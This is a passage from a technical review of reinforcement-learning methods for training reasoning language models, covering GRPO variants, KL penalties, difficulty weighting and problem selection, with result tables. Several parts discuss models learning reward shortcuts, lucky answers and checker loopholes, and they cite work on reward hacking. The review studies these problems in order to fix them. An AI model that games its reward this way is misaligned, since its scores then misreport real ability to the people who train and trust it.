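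Jiang and colleagues instead add a response to the group. If every answer is wrong, they add a correct solution with a fixed advantage of 0.2. If every answer is correct, they add a response to an unrelated question with an advantage of −0.2. Adding the unrelated response produces an update but probably teaches the model little, since a model that always solves the problem already avoids answering a different question.

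### Weighting prompts by difficulty

Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, change how much each response counts. If $\rho$ is the share of correct responses in a group, they multiply positive advantages by $w(\rho)$ and negative ones by $w(1-\rho)$, where

$$w(\rho)=0.4+\frac{1.1}{1+\exp\left[10\,(\rho-0.75)\right]}$$

If one response out of eight is correct, the correct response's advantage rises from 2.65 to 3.96, and each failure's goes from −0.38 to −0.24. If seven are correct, the one failure gets −3.96 and each success gets 0.24. These figures leave out the length reward that is also used.

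The weighting formula is symmetric, although Zhang and Zuo describe it as prioritizing hard problems. The advantages in the two groups have the same total size, which is 7% larger than in ordinary GRPO. For a group with four correct responses, the increase is 42%. The weighting mainly gives rare outcomes more influence. On hard prompts, these include the lucky correct answers with flawed reasoning that Chen, He and Zhao found. With an answer-only reward, the weighting has no effect on groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect.

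The measured benefit is small. When Zhang and Zuo added the weighting to a length reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43.8% to 45.8% on AIME 2024 and from 30.8% to 32.5% on AIME 2025. Each gain is about half a problem out of 30. The 2025 result is more reliable because they used some AIME 2024 problems to choose which version of the model to keep.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) combines the two ideas. It keeps dynamic sampling and amplifies the rare correct responses on hard prompts.

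### Limiting drift and keeping variety

A stronger KL penalty holds the model closer to its starting point. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 models with PPO on word problems and found that a KL coefficient of 0.05 was critical for preventing collapse after more than a hundred updates. They attributed this to the unusual text of the solutions, which mixed broken sentences with calculations inside special tags.

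Many recent recipes leave the penalty out. The ByteDance team dropped it because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from where it started, and Zhang and Zuo dropped it because it suppressed exploration. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets it to zero, citing evidence that it can hurt when the reward is exact. But Jiang and colleagues kept it with a coefficient of 0.001, and DeepSeek-AI kept it for R1 while regularly replacing the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, replacing the reference model works better than gradually weakening the penalty, which works better than keeping the penalty fixed.

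Training without the penalty can still collapse. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), this happened to GRPO when the only reward came at the end of an episode. But those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the copy of the model that had generated the responses, so it worked more like PPO's clip than like Havrilla and colleagues' penalty.

Whether the penalty prevents sharpening depends on the starting model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares the penalty with replay, which trains the model again on correct solutions it found earlier. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks, with a strong penalty of 0.3. A higher variety score means the model finds more distinct solutions.

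| Task | Variety, KL penalty | Variety, replay | Pass@8, KL penalty | Pass@8, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0.931 | 0.557 | 82.5% | 79.7% |
| MathIR | 0.099 | 0.039 | 20.7% | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the untrained model already had a variety score of 0.91, so staying close to it preserved useful variety. On MathIR, the penalty mostly prevented learning. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to remove, weaken or replace the penalty and concludes that simply relaxing it is not a principled solution to sharpening either.

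The KL penalty may favor shortcuts over new reasoning. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that when the reward is agreement with the majority answer, changing only the final answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing the whole trace. The same applies to copying a hint. Raising the probability of a one-letter answer from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a log ratio of 2.9, which produces a penalty of about 0.15 at a coefficient of 0.05. New reasoning spread over 200 tokens, with an average log ratio of 0.1 per token, produces a penalty of 1.0, equal to the reward for a correct answer.

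The KL penalty can also shorten the reasoning trace to almost nothing. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so only the KL penalty acted on the model. Its responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short responses incur less of the penalty, although GRPO's usual formula averages it over the tokens of a response.

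Other remedies protect variety more directly. *DAPO* raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. Under the old limit, training stops pushing up the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, so unlikely tokens have little room to become more likely. The change raised accuracy from 36% to 38%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that a bonus for unpredictability helps keep the model's choices from narrowing too much.

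Stopping supervised training earlier also helps. Havrilla and colleagues ran PPO on two models, one after two rounds of supervised training and the other after four. Their final accuracy was nearly the same, at 43% and 44%, but the first model solved 80% of problems at least once in 96 attempts, compared with 77% for the second.

### Choosing easier or harder problems

Filtering out easy prompts shifts training toward hard problems, which usually need longer solutions. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, argue that a model trained mostly on such problems learns to associate length with reward. They removed only the problems that their model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, solved in all 16 attempts, and gave extra weight to moderately easy ones. A second training stage used harder problems in order of difficulty. The reward depended only on the answer.

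| Test | Accuracy before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Tokens before | Tokens after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 21,090 | 9,368 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 5,466 | 3,162 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 8,882 | 6,290 |
| Omni-MATH-Hard | 4.6% | 35.8% | 47.4% | 29,642 | 11,612 |

The model solved one fewer of the 30 AIME problems than the original model and used less than half as many tokens. Average accuracy over six tests rose from 61.7% to 68.6%, but the whole gain came from Omni-MATH-Hard. The average over the other five fell from 73.1% to 72.8%. On Omni-MATH-Hard, the original model wrote nearly 30,000 tokens per problem and had a limit of about 42,000, so it may often have reached the limit before finishing.

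The easy problems may not be the only reason the responses got shorter. During training, the model got no reward if it failed to finish within 16,000 tokens, and at first more than 15% of its responses hit that limit. This cap also penalizes length. On a moderately easy problem, a single unfinished response among 16 would get an advantage of −3.87, which strongly discourages long responses. Bounhar and colleagues didn't run the same training without the extra easy problems, so their experiment can't separate the two causes.

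Fatemi and colleagues recommend training first on hard problems and then on ones the model can occasionally solve. They argue that training on a wrong answer makes the token that ends the response less likely, so the model tends to keep writing next time, while training on a correct answer makes stopping there more likely. Responses should therefore get longer while the model mostly fails and shorter once it begins to succeed.

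They tested the second phase on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, treating the models' earlier training as the first phase. PPO on just eight MATH problems cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 5,249 to 3,149. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 72.1% for the larger, because a large gain on multiple-choice science questions outweighed losses of one to three points on all three mathematics tests. GRPO was unreliable in this phase because training stalled once the model solved all eight problems.

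The two recipes put easy and hard problems in opposite orders, but both shortened responses, and both included a stage with many problems that the model could solve within the length limit. *ReNCE* (2026) instead recommends leaving out easy problems. Its method worked better when it used only prompts that the model got wrong at least half the time than when it just dropped unanimous groups.

Responses can also become tidier without any change to the problems. Lumeng Wu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B for 93 steps on mathematics problems with three algorithms. In every run, the average reward, the test score and pass@4 stopped improving before step 30. The model still kept writing less after its final answer, mainly because extremely long responses, already rare, became rarer. This doesn't show that the reasoning before the answer improved.

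The choice of problems matters most for shortcuts. In the two-strategy example with 95% easy tasks, dynamic sampling leaves the shortcut ahead because it doesn't change the direction of the update. A filter like the one in *ReNCE* can change that direction. If the model uses each strategy half the time, about 96% of the groups that survive the filter come from hard tasks, where reasoning outperforms the shortcut. However, only one group in 22 survives.

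Such a filter works only if the shortcut fails on some training problems. If the shortcut works on all of them, new responses to the same problems can't reveal it. Fatemi and colleagues nevertheless expect little overfitting even from a handful of problems, because the model keeps generating new responses. The ByteDance team found that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on validation problems, which they call overfitting.

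### Comparisons with trace terms

No study appears to have trained the same model on the same data with a quality term in one run and one of these remedies in another. Yu and colleagues come closest, since expert traces raised accuracy in their experiments and rewards for reasoning didn't, but they tested the two separately. Three other studies added a trace term and another remedy one after the other. The table shows the gain on AIME 2024 at each step, in percentage points:

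| Study | Trace term | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO*, 32B | 3 (penalty near the length limit) | 8 (dynamic sampling) |
| Zhang and Zuo, 7B | 0.7 (brevity reward) | 2.0 (difficulty weighting) |
| Jiang and colleagues, 1.5B | 1.5 (penalty for long, repetitive text) | 5.4 (repairing unanimous groups) |

The other remedy produced a larger gain in each comparison, but the reward terms compared with it all score the form of the reasoning and were intended partly to save tokens or steady the training. The order of the steps may also affect the gains. Zhang and Zuo's figure of 0.7 includes the effect of GRPO itself, because they compare with the untrained model. Jiang and colleagues list AIME 2024 in both their training data and their tests.

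Havrilla and colleagues compared a step reward with a different training method. On GSM8K, their 7-billion-parameter model reached 44% with PPO and an answer-only reward, and 43% when it also earned reward for steps that matched a reference solution. Expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate its own correct samples, reached 48%. The step reward also lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 96 attempts from 77% to 71%. They suspect it made the model overfit to the reference solutions. Rewarding reasoning against a fixed reference can therefore add to the narrowing that the reward may be meant to prevent.

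| Remedy | Lost signal | Sharpening | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | Fills the batch, but teaches nothing from dropped prompts | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| More samples or a higher temperature | Helps if results become mixed | May preserve rarer solutions | No direct effect |
| Difficulty weighting | No help in unanimous groups | Strengthens rare successes, including lucky ones | Helps only if hard prompts expose the shortcut |
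| KL penalty | No help | Helps if the starting model is varied, but can block learning | May favor a cheap change of answer |
| Looser upper clip or entropy bonus | Indirect help through variety | Helps | No direct effect |
| Training mostly on harder prompts | Helps while the model sometimes succeeds | Unclear | Helps if the shortcut fails on them |
| Expert traces first | Helps when the model lacks a method | Too much imitation reduces variety | Can make reasoning worth using |
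| Stricter answer checker | No direct effect | No direct effect | Helps when the checker was the loophole |
| Quality term | Restores differences between correct answers | Little help | Helps if the scorer can recognize real reasoning |
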